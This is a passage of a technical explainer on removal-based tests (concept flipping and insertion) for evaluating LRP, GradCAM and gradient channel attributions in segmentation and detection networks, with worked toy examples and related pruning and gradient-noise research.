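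The other three networks came from existing implementations. DeepLabV3+, the second segmentation network, contains a ResNet-50 and was trained on Pascal VOC 2012, a collection of photographs of common objects. The detectors are the medium version of YOLOv5 and the small version of YOLOv6, both trained on MS COCO 2017, a larger collection of everyday scenes.

Only the two detectors share a dataset, and each network has a different architecture. If a method does well on one network and badly on another, the results alone can't show whether the task, the architecture or the data caused the difference.

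### Switching channels off and on

Dreyer and colleagues took 100 random predictions from each network. For a given prediction and layer, they scored all the channels with one method. They then set the channels' activations to zero cumulatively, one channel at a time from the highest score down, and reran the rest of the network after each step. They call this concept flipping, after pixel flipping, a test from the first LRP paper that alters an image's pixels in order of relevance. The scores come from the intact network, so the ranking does not change as channels are set to zero.

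For a detector, they recorded the change in the class logit of the chosen box. For a segmentation network, they averaged the change in the logits over the pixels of the predicted outline. Using logits makes the test sensitive to damage that doesn't change the network's decision. If a horse's logit falls from 20 to 12 and every other class is below 5, the network still finds the horse, but the test records a drop of 8.

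Concept insertion starts with every channel in the layer set to zero and restores the original activations, again from the highest-ranked channel down. Flipping tests whether removing the top channels changes the network's output while the rest are in place, and insertion tests how much of that output the top channels can restore on their own.

The invented network from the last section illustrates the flipping curves. Its output was *y* = ReLU(2A + 6B − D) + ReLU(C) + 0 × E, which came to 14. The table gives the change in *y* after each removal for three of the rankings.

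| Ranking | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | 5 removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon (A, B, C, E, D) | −7 | −9 | −14 | −14 | −14 | 10.2 |
| LRP-z+ (C, A, B, E, D) | −5 | −12 | −14 | −14 | −14 | 10.4 |
| Activation (E, C, D, A, B) | 0 | −5 | −1 | −8 | −14 | 4.2 |

All three curves start at 0 and end at −14, because every method begins with the intact layer and finishes with an empty one, so they differ only in between. Ranking by activation removes E first, although the network doesn't use it. It removes D third, which raises *y* from 9 to 13 because D was lowering the output.

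### From a curve to a score

Dreyer and colleagues reduce each curve to an area so that they can compare methods across thousands of curves. They use the area under the curve for insertion and the area over the curve, up to the line for an unchanged output, for flipping. A larger area is better in both tests because it means that the output changed sooner.

They give no formula in the preprint, but the usual one joins the points with straight lines. If *d*ₖ is the drop in the logit after *k* of *n* removals, and *d*₀ is 0, then

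area = (1/*n*) Σₖ (*d*ₖ₋₁ + *d*ₖ) / 2

where *k* runs from 1 to *n*. For the LRP-epsilon ranking in the table, the five steps have average drops of 3.5, 8, 11.5, 14 and 14. These add up to 51, and dividing by 5 gives 10.2.

Dividing by *n* treats the horizontal axis as a fraction from 0 to 1. The published scores must use something close to this, because they would be a hundred times larger if the axis ran from 0 to 100%, as it does in the plots. On the 0 to 1 axis, the area is the average drop in the logit over the course of the removal, so a score of 4.54 means that the logit was on average 4.54 below its original value.

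An average like this can hide differences between methods. In the table, LRP-epsilon is ahead after one removal and LRP-z+ after two, but their areas are almost the same. A random order would score 6.6 on average, so ranking by activation is worse than chance here. Dreyer and colleagues include a random order in their plot of a single layer but not in their table of final scores, so that table ranks the methods without showing how far any of them beat chance.

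Insertion and flipping give different areas for the same rankings. When features are inserted in the LRP-epsilon order, *y* rises from 0 to 7, 13 and 18, stays at 18 when E is restored, and falls to 14 when D is restored. The area is 12.6, compared with 10.2 for flipping. LRP-z+ gets at most 12.0 on insertion, so it does worse than LRP-epsilon there, although it does better on flipping.

If each channel added a fixed amount to the output, the two tests would always agree, because inserting a group of channels would raise the output by exactly as much as removing the group lowers it. Here A and B add 13 when they are the only channels on, but removing them from the intact network lowers the output by only 9. In the intact network, D already cancels 4 of the 13, and the ReLU keeps the output from going below zero when A and B are removed. In the 2023 table, the insertion score is higher than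 the flipping score in 22 of the 24 pairs, so the channels of the four real networks don't add fixed amounts either. We would expect this pattern if the remaining channels partly make up for the ones removed, or if the channels that oppose the output come last in the ranking.

### Why some layers count for more

Dreyer and colleagues repeated the tests in every convolutional layer of the UNet, every second one in DeepLabV3+ and every fourth one in the two detectors, or about 20 layers per network. They averaged the areas over the layers. The 2023 table has 12 numbers for each network, one for each of the six methods on each of the two tests, and together they summarize roughly 24,000 curves.

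The areas vary strongly from layer to layer even with the same method, which Dreyer and colleagues attribute to shortcut connections. A UNet has an encoder, which shrinks the picture in stages, and a decoder, which enlarges it again to produce the outline. Shortcuts carry the channels of each encoder stage directly to the matching decoder stage. If we empty a layer deep in the encoder, the decoder still receives everything that the shallower layers detected, but if we empty one of the first layers, the shortcuts have little left to carry. Consistent with this, the measured effect shrinks with depth in the encoder, at least up to layer 10. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that the network's lower layers detect many of the features it uses.

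The other networks also have bypasses, because they add together the results of parallel branches. Zeroing a channel in one branch leaves the others running. The explanation is therefore plausible for all four networks, but it remains an interpretation because the comparison includes no network without bypasses.

These differences affect the final score, because an average of raw areas gives the most weight to layers where removal does the most damage. Suppose that emptying one layer lowers the output by 10 logits and emptying another lowers it by 1. Method P has areas of 7 and 0.4 in the two layers, and method Q has areas of 6 and 0.8. P has the higher average, 3.7 to 3.4, although Q did twice as well in the second layer. If we first divide each area by the drop from emptying that layer, Q has the higher average, 0.70 to 0.55. Both averages are valid, but the raw one shows which method best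 predicts damage to the output, while the rescaled one gives equal weight to each layer, even one the network uses little.

For the same reason, scores for different networks aren't comparable. The UNet's scores are about three times those of YOLOv6, possibly only because the UNet has larger logits or because emptying its layers does more harm. The difference doesn't show that the methods explain the UNet better.

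### The 2023 scores

These are the scores that Dreyer and colleagues reported in 2023, with the highest in each column in bold. For concept flipping:

| Method | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon | **4.54** | 3.25 | **2.43** | **1.42** |
| LRP-gamma | 4.51 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 1.34 |
| LRP-z+ | 4.24 | 2.52 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| GradCAM | 4.41 | **3.79** | 1.81 | 1.11 |
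| Plain gradient | 4.45 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.10 |
| Activation | 2.83 | 2.10 | 1.49 | 0.82 |

For concept insertion:

| Method | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon | **5.38** | 3.29 | **2.79** | 1.42 |
| LRP-gamma | 5.16 | 2.75 | 2.63 | **1.72** |
| LRP-z+ | 4.64 | 2.62 | 2.49 | 1.66 |
| GradCAM | 5.27 | **3.91** | 2.37 | 1.25 |
| Plain gradient | 5.25 | 3.77 | 2.36 | 1.23 |
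| Activation | 3.49 | 2.36 | 2.17 | 1.14 |

Activation is last in all eight columns, as Dreyer and colleagues expected of a score that doesn't depend on which object is being explained. It is 33% below the next-lowest method on the UNet's flipping test, but only 7 or 8% below the plain gradient on the insertion tests for the two detectors. Ranking channels by activation still finds many that matter, even though it doesn't take the output into account, presumably because a channel with no activation can't contribute anything.

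LRP-epsilon ranks first in five of the eight columns and never below third. Some of its leads are too small to mean much. On the UNet's flipping test, it beats LRP-gamma by 0.03, and all five methods other than activation are within 0.30 of one another. Dreyer and colleagues plot standard errors but give none for these final averages. On YOLOv5's flipping test, LRP-epsilon's 0.36 lead over LRP-gamma is much more convincing.

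The methods rank in nearly opposite orders on DeepLabV3+ and YOLOv5. On DeepLabV3+, GradCAM and the plain gradient lead, followed by LRP-epsilon, LRP-gamma and LRP-z+. On YOLOv5, the three LRP rules come first, and GradCAM and the gradient are well behind, just above activation. All three LRP rules also rank above GradCAM and the gradient on YOLOv6. The type of task alone doesn't explain the difference, because the UNet also does segmentation and these methods score about the same on it.

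The results for GradCAM depend on how Dreyer and colleagues turned a method for drawing heatmaps into a score for channels, but they don't write out the formula. They say that they score channels by summing over positions, and write elsewhere that GradCAM "effectively rescales latent activations". Both remarks fit the score in the last section, a channel's average gradient times the sum of its activations. Their GitHub code is an adaptation for easier use, and they offer the code that reproduces the paper as a separate download. If they applied GradCAM's ReLU to each channel separately, it would make little difference, because in a ReLU network the channels with positive scores would keep their order and only those with negative scores would become tied.

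If that is the right formula, GradCAM may credit a channel for being active away from the object, which LRP-epsilon avoids by working position by position. This fits the results for the detectors, where LRP-epsilon is ahead of GradCAM by 0.17 to 0.62. It doesn't explain DeepLabV3+, where GradCAM is ahead by 0.54 in flipping and 0.62 in insertion. Ignoring positions shouldn't improve the results unless the position-by-position products are unreliable. Other differences between the methods may also contribute, such as the special rule that LRP needs where branches merge in a ResNet. The comparison doesn't separate these possibilities.

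GradCAM and the plain gradient have almost the same areas on three of the networks, and GradCAM is slightly ahead on DeepLabV3+. This is surprising because the GradCAM score is the gradient score multiplied by the channel's average activation, and in the invented network that factor was enough to reorder the channels. But the two methods may still rank channels differently, since two methods can pick different channels and do the same amount of damage.

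On YOLOv6, the most faithful method also depends on the test. LRP-epsilon is best at finding channels whose removal hurts the prediction (flipping), with 1.42 against 1.34 for LRP-gamma. LRP-gamma is clearly better at finding channels that can support the prediction with the rest switched off (insertion), with 1.72 against 1.42. Flipping is the relevant test for someone who wants to know what a detection would lose without certain features, and insertion is the relevant test for someone who wants a small set of features that can produce the detection.

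Dreyer and colleagues also used flipping on individual pictures to check whether background features affect a detection. In some cases, zeroing only three background channels made YOLOv6 miss a surfboard. Averages over whole curves barely reflect this effect, because the layer has 512 channels and most of the area comes from stages where far more than three have been zeroed.

### What changed since the preprint

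Dreyer and colleagues' 2022 preprint has a different table of results from their workshop paper, published in the proceedings of the 2023 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition. The preprint did not yet include GradCAM. In its table, the plain gradient led in three of the eight columns (both tests on DeepLabV3+ and insertion on the UNet), LRP-epsilon in another three, and LRP-gamma in two. Dreyer and colleagues therefore named both the gradient and LRP-epsilon as mostly the best in 2022, but only LRP-epsilon in 2023.

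On the detectors, little had changed. No score that appears in both versions moved by more than 0.05, and LRP-epsilon led in the same three of the four columns. On DeepLabV3+, the scores for LRP-gamma, LRP-z+, the gradient and activation are identical to two decimal places in both tests, and LRP-epsilon rose by 0.01 in one and 0.02 in the other. The gradient lost its first place there only because GradCAM joined the comparison. LRP-epsilon's two additional wins both come from the UNet:

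| Method | Flipping 2022 | Flipping 2023 | Change | Insertion 2022 | Insertion 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon | 4.32 | 4.54 | +5% | 5.18 | 5.38 | +4% |
| LRP-gamma | 4.90 | 4.51 | −8% | 5.54 | 5.16 | −7% |
| LRP-z+ | 4.57 | 4.24 | −7% | 4.96 | 4.64 | −6% |
| Plain gradient | 4.81 | 4.45 | −7% | 5.65 | 5.25 | −7% |
| Activation (2022: maximum) | 3.03 | 2.83 | −7% | 3.72 | 3.49 | −6% |

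Every method except LRP-epsilon fell by 6 to 8% and kept its place relative to the others. LRP-epsilon rose, moving from fourth to first in flipping and from third to first in insertion.

This may be because the starting relevance at each pixel changed from 1 in the first version to the pixel's logit in the second. LRP-epsilon matches gradient times activation only when it starts from the logits. The removal test measures the average of those logits, so we should expect LRP-epsilon to improve when it starts from them.

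We can't conclude from the other results that this is what happened. DeepLabV3+ is also a segmentation network, and its LRP-epsilon scores hardly changed. That could be because its logits vary so little within an outline that the starting relevance barely affects the ranking, but we can't check this from the two tables. The starting relevance also can't explain why activation's scores fell on the UNet, since ranking by activation doesn't use it. Something else must have changed, such as the sample of predictions or the network itself. Without knowing what, we can't say how much of LRP-epsilon's rise came from the new starting point.

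The UNet results are therefore weak evidence for any order among the five methods that beat activation. Activation's flipping score changed by 0.20 between the versions, and the whole range from LRP-z+ to LRP-epsilon in 2023 is 0.30. Dismissing every difference smaller than 0.20 would be too strict, because the other methods' scores moved together and stayed in the same order, but the method that now ranks first is the one that changed position.

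In the preprint, activation is not always last. For YOLOv6, mean activation scored 1.35 in insertion, better than the plain gradient (1.19) and nearly as good as LRP-epsilon (1.37). Maximum activation scored only 1.15. In flipping, the mean (1.00) was behind the gradient (1.09), but not far behind. On the UNet, the maximum did slightly better than the mean in both tests. The 2023 version appears to report the maximum. If it had reported the mean, and the mean's score had been the same as in the preprint, activation would have beaten both GradCAM and the plain gradient in the YOLOv6 insertion test. Neither form of activation came first in either version, and both were far behind the best method in nearly every column.

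### Do LRP-gamma and LRP-z+ catch up?

Dreyer and colleagues write that LRP-epsilon, the gradient and GradCAM often cause the steepest change when the first channels are removed, but that LRP-gamma and LRP-z+ often do better as more are removed. They attribute the early result to the gradient's accuracy for small changes, and the later one to LRP-gamma and LRP-z+ filtering out noise and so capturing the important features more globally.

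They illustrate this with flipping curves for one layer of the UNet, which they call a typical outcome. Each curve is an average over 100 predictions, with the standard error shaded. These curves show that such a crossing occurs, but not how often it occurs in other layers or networks. The table of final scores can't show this either, because each score covers a whole curve, and the layer-by-layer results in the preprint's appendix are also areas over whole curves.

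The final scores limit how large the effect can be. In the 2023 table, LRP-epsilon has a larger area than LRP-gamma in seven of the eight columns, and a larger area than LRP-z+ in seven. The area weights every stage of the removal equally, so a method that overtook early and stayed well ahead would normally have the larger area. On DeepLabV3+, LRP-epsilon beats LRP-gamma by 0.47 in flipping, so any later lead for LRP-gamma must be smaller on average or shorter than LRP-epsilon's early lead. On the UNet in 2023, the two differ by only 0.03, so either could have overtaken the other by a substantial margin.

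The exception in both comparisons is insertion on YOLOv6, where LRP-gamma beats LRP-epsilon by 0.30 and LRP-z+ beats it by 0.24. An advantage that appears only at later channels could produce this result, but so could one present from the first channel. The preprint's figures support the claim slightly more. LRP-gamma beat LRP-epsilon in three of the eight columns, including both for the UNet, the network in the illustration. LRP-z+ beat LRP-epsilon in two.

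A better test would report the drop at fixed points, such as after 5, 20 and 50% of the channels, for every layer and network. The early figures would also be more useful to most readers of such explanations, who are unlikely to look at half the channels in a layer to understand one detection.

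## Why can the order of the methods change as more features are removed?

Each method scores the channels once, on the intact network. When a removal test reaches the tenth channel, nine others are already gone, so the score may no longer predict what removing the tenth will do. That should make every ranking less reliable as the test goes on, but it doesn't explain why LRP-gamma and LRP-z+ overtook the others in the UNet layer that Dreyer and colleagues plotted. One possible reason is that channels feeding the same ReLU can have a smaller effect together than their separate effects suggest, and the LRP rules differ in how far they allow for this. Dreyer and colleagues' explanation is that the gradient is noisy and that LRP-gamma and LRP-z+ filter out the noise.

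### What the gradient predicts

Let *y*(*a*) be the logit as a function of one channel's activation *a*, with the other channels in the layer fixed. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates the logit after we set the channel to zero:

*y*(0) = *y*(*a*) − *a* · ∂*y*/∂*a* + remainder

If we ignore the remainder, removing the channel lowers the logit by *a* · ∂*y*/∂*a*, which is gradient times activation. There is also an exact version:

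drop = *a* × (average of ∂*y*/∂*a* as the activation shrinks from *a* to 0)

In a ReLU network, the gradient stays constant until a ReLU in a later layer switches on or off or, with max-pooling, a different position becomes the largest. If neither happens on the way to zero, the average gradient equals the starting gradient and the estimate is exact. This is why the estimate matched the effect of removing each channel on its own in the five-channel network from the earlier sections.

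Likewise, if no ReLU switches while a group of channels shrinks to zero together, the drop is the sum of their scores. But each removal shifts the sums in the layers above, and the further these sums shift, the more of them are likely to cross zero and switch a ReLU. The scores therefore tend to predict the drop less accurately as more channels are removed.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, derived the same estimate for a different purpose. Pruning deletes a network's least useful channels to make it faster, so it also requires predicting the effect of each removal, measured here as the change in the network's error over many pictures instead of the drop in one logit. They neglect the remainder, mainly because it takes a lot of computation and partly because they expect ReLUs to keep it small. They also treat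 the channels as independent, although they acknowledge that the channels aren't.

To check the estimate, they removed the 4,224 channels of a VGG-16 network retrained to recognise bird species, one at a time, and ranked them by how much the error changed. Within a layer, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.73 with gradient times activation (ignoring its sign) and 0.56 with mean activation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Across five combinations of network and dataset, the correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.81 for gradient times activation and from 0.09 to 0.65 for mean activation.

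In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) later reported an average correlation of 0.87 within the layers of a ResNet-101, using the square of the same quantity. The correlation depends on where the gradient is taken. In a smaller ResNet, it was about 0.95 for the first convolution of each block when they took the gradient after BatchNorm and 0.28 when they took it before. The first-order estimate can therefore be a good guide to single removals in real networks, at least when averaged over many pictures.

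### What the plain gradient leaves out

Dreyer and colleagues say that LRP-epsilon, GradCAM and the plain gradient lead early because the gradient measures the model's local sensitivity. The plain gradient only partly predicts the effect of removing a channel, because that effect also depends on the channel's activation, which is how much its value changes when we set it to zero.

In the five-channel network, the plain gradient ranks B above A, although removing B lowers the output by 6 and removing A lowers it by 7. The mistake is small here because A's larger activation only slightly outweighs B's larger gradient. A channel with a gradient of 100 and an activation of 0.01 would rank above both, but removing it would lower the output by only 1.

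The omission matters less over a whole removal curve than these examples suggest. After two removals, the plain gradient and LRP-epsilon have both removed A and B, though in opposite orders, and the output has fallen by 9 in each case. When a layer has hundreds of channels, swapping channels with similar ranks hardly changes the area. This may partly explain why the plain gradient and GradCAM scored so similarly on all four networks.

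### Removing the five channels in turn

The output of the five-channel network is *y* = ReLU(2A + 6B − D) + ReLU(C) + 0 × E, which comes to (7 + 6 − 4) + 5 = 14. The table shows how far it has fallen after one, two and three removals, and the mean drop over all five. (This mean is 1.4 higher than the area in the last section for every ranking, so the comparisons are the same.)

| Ranking | Order | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Mean over 5 |
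|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | E, C, D, A, B | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Plain gradient | B, A, C, E, D | 6 | 9 | 14 | 11.4 |
| LRP-epsilon | A, B, C, E, D | 7 | 9 | 14 | 11.6 |
| LRP-z+ | C, A, B, E, D | 5 | 12 | 14 | 11.8 |
| LRP-gamma (γ = 1) | A, C, B, E, D | 7 | 12 | 14 | 12.2 |

LRP-z+ overtakes LRP-epsilon at the second removal, and LRP-gamma with γ = 1 matches the best result at every stage.

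B causes the crossing. In the intact network, removing B lowers the output by 6, exactly as LRP-epsilon predicts. Once A is gone, the sum at the first ReLU is only 2, made up of 6 from B and −4 from D. As B shrinks from 1 to 0, this sum reaches zero when B is two thirds, and the output doesn't change after that. The gradient is therefore 6 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. It averages 2 over the whole path, so removing B now lowers the output by only 2. Removing C still lowers it by 5, because C has a ReLU to itself.

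Updating the scores after each removal doesn't fix this here. With A gone, the first ReLU is still on, so B's gradient is still 6 and its gradient times activation is still 6, compared with 5 for C. The updated ranking still removes B next. Actually trying each removal would show that C is the better choice, because it measures what happens after the ReLU switches off.

LRP-z+ does better on the second removal because of how it divides the first neuron's output. That output is 9, so removing inputs can never lower it by more than 9. LRP-epsilon nevertheless gives A and B a total of 13, which it balances with −4 for D. LRP-z+ gives them exactly 9:

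| Removed from the intact network | Actual drop | LRP-epsilon | LRP-gamma (γ = 1) | LRP-z+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 7 | 7 | 5.73 | 4.85 |
| B alone | 6 | 6 | 4.91 | 4.15 |
| A and B | 9 | 13 | 10.64 | 9 |

LRP-epsilon correctly predicts the effect of removing either channel alone but overestimates the effect of removing both, while LRP-z+ is exact only for the pair and too low for each channel alone. The same pattern holds for any ReLU neuron without a bias whose positive contributions sum to *P* and negative ones to −*N*, with *P* larger than *N*. If we remove positive contributions worth *r*, the output falls by *r* until it reaches zero, after which the total drop stays at *P* − *N*. LRP-epsilon predicts a drop of *r*. LRP-z+ predicts *r*(*P* − *N*)/*P*, which is correct once all the positive contributions are gone. On a graph of output against the amount removed, LRP-epsilon's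 prediction is a line that continues the initial slope, and LRP-z+'s is a straight line joining the curve's two endpoints.

This may be what Dreyer and colleagues mean when they say that LRP-gamma and LRP-z+ represent important features "in a more global manner". If D were zero, no contribution would oppose A and B, so the three rules would give the same scores and there would be no crossing.

These numbers are invented, and only one layer of ReLUs separates the channels from the output. The example shows that thresholds can make the curves cross, but it isn't evidence that they caused the crossing in the UNet, where the channels' effects pass through many layers. The best removal order also doesn't have to match the fairest division of credit. The Shapley values from the first section, which average a channel's effect over all combinations of the others, would be 6.33 for A, 5.33 for B and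 5 for C. Ranking the channels by these values would mean removing B before C, as with LRP-epsilon.

### Channels that can replace each other

Removing A and B together has a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, whereas removing redundant channels together has a larger one. For example, the two interchangeable channels from the first section, renamed S and T here, give a logit of 1 − ReLU(1 − S − T), which falls only if we remove both.

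Only activation gives S and T a score above zero. The gradient is zero for both channels, so the plain gradient, GradCAM and gradient times activation all score them zero. The three LRP rules do too, because the logit of 1 comes entirely from the constant and the ReLU, which is off, has no relevance to pass on. Updating the scores after removing S doesn't help, since T's gradient is still zero. Even if we measured every removal directly, we would discover T's effect only after removing S, and we would have no reason to remove S early.

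Perfect redundancy of this kind can't make the LRP curves cross, because all three rules give S and T the same score of zero. But at the start of a test, when the replacements are still in place, it can make all three rules look better than they are.

### Evidence from pruning

Pruning experiments show that interactions between channels matter in real networks. Molchanov and colleagues removed channels from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, without retraining it between removals. Rankings fixed at the start did clearly worse than rankings updated after each round of removals. This held even when the ranking came from measuring the effect of removing each channel on its own, which involves no gradient approximation error. The difference must therefore come mainly from changes in what each channel does once others are gone.

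Updating the ranking also helped in a larger network. The same researchers got an error of 25.3% when they removed 10,000 channels from a ResNet-101 in one step and then retrained it, and 24.6% when they removed channels gradually and updated the ranking as they went. The difference may be small because retraining can repair much of the damage from a poor choice of channels.

In the 2016 paper, Molchanov and colleagues had found another sign that the effects of removing channels separately don't sum to the effect of removing them together. Accuracy held up better when they first pruned the channels whose removal changed the error least in either direction, rather than those whose removal lowered it. They concluded that many individually large changes, even ones that seem helpful, accumulate and cause instability.

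Molchanov and colleagues tested how much is lost by choosing channels one at a time, even with updated measurements. They used the first layer of LeNet3, a small network, where there are only 16 channels and every possible combination of removals can be tried. They compared the best combination with a greedy procedure that measured each remaining channel and removed the one whose removal did the least damage. For small numbers of removals, the best combination was not significantly better.

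These results are only indirect evidence about flipping tests, because pruning removes the least important channels first and tries to keep the error low, whereas flipping removes the most important ones first. Each flipping step probably changes the sums in later layers more than a pruning step does, so we expect interactions to matter sooner. The pruning experiments support the view that rankings deteriorate, but none of them included LRP-gamma or LRP-z+, so they don't show that the rankings from these two rules deteriorate less.

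### Noise in the gradient

Dreyer and colleagues start their explanation from the observation that gradients in deep networks can vary erratically, citing *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017). Balduzzi and colleagues first built networks that map one number to another, with 200 ReLU neurons in each layer and random weights. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

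This happens because a ReLU network's gradient is a sum over all the paths from the input to the output. A path is open if every ReLU along it is on. Each open path adds the product of its weights, and the other paths add nothing. For two typical inputs to a network with random weights, half of the neurons in a layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, so half of the neurons that are on for one input are also on for the other. Over *L* layers, only 1 in 2^*L* of the paths that are open for one input is also open for the other. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the correlation between the two gradients falls at the same rate, to about 0.001 after ten layers.

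Shortcuts reduce the problem because they carry a signal past the ReLUs. In a ResNet without BatchNorm, the correlation falls by a quarter per block instead of a half per layer. With BatchNorm, it falls only in proportion to 1/√*L*. For a 100-layer ResNet, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network scales each block's contribution to a tenth. They also found that shortcuts preserved more of the gradients' structure in convolutional networks that processed CIFAR-10 images.

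The proofs apply to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. The proofs are also about gradients at different inputs, whereas a flipping test keeps the same picture and removes channels. Removing one channel out of 512 should switch few ReLUs, so the gradient should change much less than it would between two unrelated pictures. Removing half the channels may change it a great deal. Shattering is therefore more relevant to the later part of a removal curve, where the original gradient is most out of date. It partly overlaps with the threshold explanation, because it also happens when ReLUs switch.

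The second part of the noise argument is about the cancelling contributions that Dreyer and colleagues blame for LRP-epsilon's noise. In the earlier example, a neuron received contributions of 100 and −99.9 and output only 0.1.

Cancellation has a larger effect when it happens in several layers. The first neuron in the five-channel network receives 7, 6 and −4 and outputs 9. LRP-epsilon passes down scores whose absolute values add up to 17, which is 1.9 times the neuron's relevance. If every neuron in ten successive layers had the same mix of contributions, this total could grow by a factor of up to about 580 with LRP-epsilon, about 150 with LRP-gamma at γ = 0.25, and about 22 at γ = 1. With LRP-z+, it wouldn't grow. The growth could be smaller than these limits because positive and negative relevances can cancel when they reach the same channel.

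A large score can be correct, however. Removing the channel that contributes −99.9 would raise the neuron's output by 99.9. The channel that contributes 100 has a misleading score, because removing it lowers the output only from 0.1 to 0. The error comes from the ReLU's threshold, as it did for A and B, but here it affects the first removal.

LRP-epsilon often causes the steepest initial drop, which is a difficulty for the noise explanation. If inflated scores put unimportant channels at the top of its ranking, its curve should be worse from the start. The explanation can still work if the noise is moderate. The most important channels may have scores far above the noise, while channels further down have similar scores that the noise puts in the wrong order. LRP-gamma would then catch up when the test reached the middle of the ranking.

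The noise explanation partly fits the differences between networks. DeepLabV3+ contains a ResNet, whose shortcuts should limit shattering, and GradCAM and the plain gradient beat LRP-gamma and LRP-z+ on it by wide margins. But YOLOv5 also adds parallel branches together, and all three LRP rules beat the plain gradient on it. The 2016 pruning results also call for caution. If distance from the output were the main source of noise, gradient times activation should be least reliable in the first layer, yet on the bird network its correlation with measured removals was 0.95 in the first layer, 0.54 in the eighth and 0.77 in the last. However, these scores are averages over many pictures, and averaging would remove much of the noise that affects a single prediction.

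### Telling the explanations apart

Under both explanations, LRP-gamma may catch up with LRP-epsilon, so the crossing alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Comparing flipping with insertion looks more promising. In the five-channel network, LRP-z+ beats LRP-epsilon in flipping but loses to it in insertion, where D is still absent when A and B return. If such thresholds were the cause in real networks, LRP-gamma and LRP-z+ should do better, relative to LRP-epsilon, in flipping than in insertion.

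In the 2023 scores, LRP-gamma compares worse with LRP-epsilon in insertion than in flipping on the UNet, but better on the two detectors. On the UNet, it is 0.03 behind in flipping and 0.22 behind in insertion. On YOLOv5, it is 0.36 behind in flipping and 0.16 behind in insertion. On YOLOv6, it is 0.08 behind in flipping but 0.30 ahead in insertion. LRP-z+ follows the same pattern on all three networks.

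The detectors' results don't rule out thresholds, because the prediction depends on where the opposition comes from. Suppose we replace D with a fixed bias of −4, which is present even when every channel is off. The LRP-epsilon order then raises the output to 3, 9 and 14, and the LRP-z+ order raises it to 5, 8 and 14, so LRP-z+ does slightly better on average. We can't tell from the published areas which situation is more common in a detector.

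The most informative addition would be a ranking of channels by the measured effect of removing each one alone from the intact network. This ranking has no gradient noise, but it still ignores how the effects combine when several channels are removed. If LRP-gamma overtook this ranking too, gradient noise couldn't be the reason. If the ranking stayed ahead of LRP-gamma throughout, LRP-epsilon's decline would more likely come from errors in estimating the individual effects. For a layer with 512 channels, measuring these effects would take 512 partial runs of the network per prediction, about as many as the flipping test itself.

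Recomputing the LRP-epsilon scores after every removal would show how much of the gap with LRP-gamma is due to out-of-date scores. If the gap closed, the original scores must have gone out of date. If it remained, the cause could be noise, or thresholds that the next removal would cross, as with B. One could also measure each single removal again after every step, but that would take about 131,000 runs for one prediction in a layer of 512 channels.

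Reporting the drop at fixed points, as suggested in the last section, would also show in how many layers the order of the methods changes and how early it changes.

Finally, one could vary γ to move gradually between the three LRP rules. In the five-channel network, every γ below 9 gives the best result after one removal, and every γ above 0.82 does so after two. If thresholds change the order of the methods in a real network, the best γ should likewise increase with the number of channels removed. If noise in each score changes it instead, a larger γ should also improve predictions of single removals, especially where many contributions cancel.

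*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) recommends a γ above zero to make explanations more robust, but γ changes more than robustness to noise. Varying ε would help to isolate the effect of noise. According to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), ε is meant to absorb relevance when contributions are weak or contradictory, and *ECQx* (2021), a paper on compressing networks, says that a large enough ε can suppress noise. The usual ε of one millionth filters out only almost perfect cancellations. With ε = 10, the channel that contributed 100 to the nearly cancelled neuron would receive a score of about 1. But in the five-channel network, no value of ε at the two ReLUs puts C above B, because ε takes a larger share from C's neuron, which has the smaller sum. An improvement from a larger ε would therefore point to noise, while one that appeared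 only with a larger γ would point to thresholds.

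## How far can a removal test be trusted?

All the tests described or suggested so far treat a drop in the output as evidence that the network used what was removed. But the size of the drop also depends on what replaces the channel, the order of removal, and how the network responds to internal states that didn't occur in training. Most research on these problems is about pixel flipping, the older test that removes parts of the image, so some of the findings may not hold for channels.

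### Damage or use?

A network may misclassify a photograph with half its pixels blanked out because the missing pixels held information it needed, or because its training set contained nothing similar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used retraining to separate the two causes. They replaced the pixels that a method ranked highest with a fixed, uninformative value in both the training and test pictures, then trained a new network on the modified training pictures. With 90% of the pixels removed, a retrained network still reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 76.68% on intact pictures. Much of the information had survived, so a steep fall in accuracy without retraining may occur largely because the pictures are unfamiliar.

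*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compares GradCAM, the gradient and several other methods with random removal, and concludes that the network's score falls both because information is missing and because scattered removals leave pixels isolated. Zeroing a channel can't leave scattered holes, because it removes the channel at every position at once.

According to Kumar and Ahuja's *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), the general objection does apply inside a network. In a supplement to the preprint, they tested this on an intermediate layer of a ResNet-50. They described the layer's activations in terms of ten concepts, each a pattern across many channels, and deleted the concepts one by one. An anomaly detector then checked whether the resulting activations still looked like those of ordinary pictures. When the concepts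 came from clustering or non-negative matrix factorisation, the detector flagged significantly more pictures as more concepts were deleted, though with matrix factorisation the increase began only after the seventh deletion. When the concepts came from principal component analysis, the detector flagged no pictures, because that procedure leaves the average activations in place.

The anomaly detector also accepted the layer when every activation was zero. An ordinary photograph is unlikely to produce such a layer, so we shouldn't rely on the detector for extreme states, including the one concept insertion starts from.

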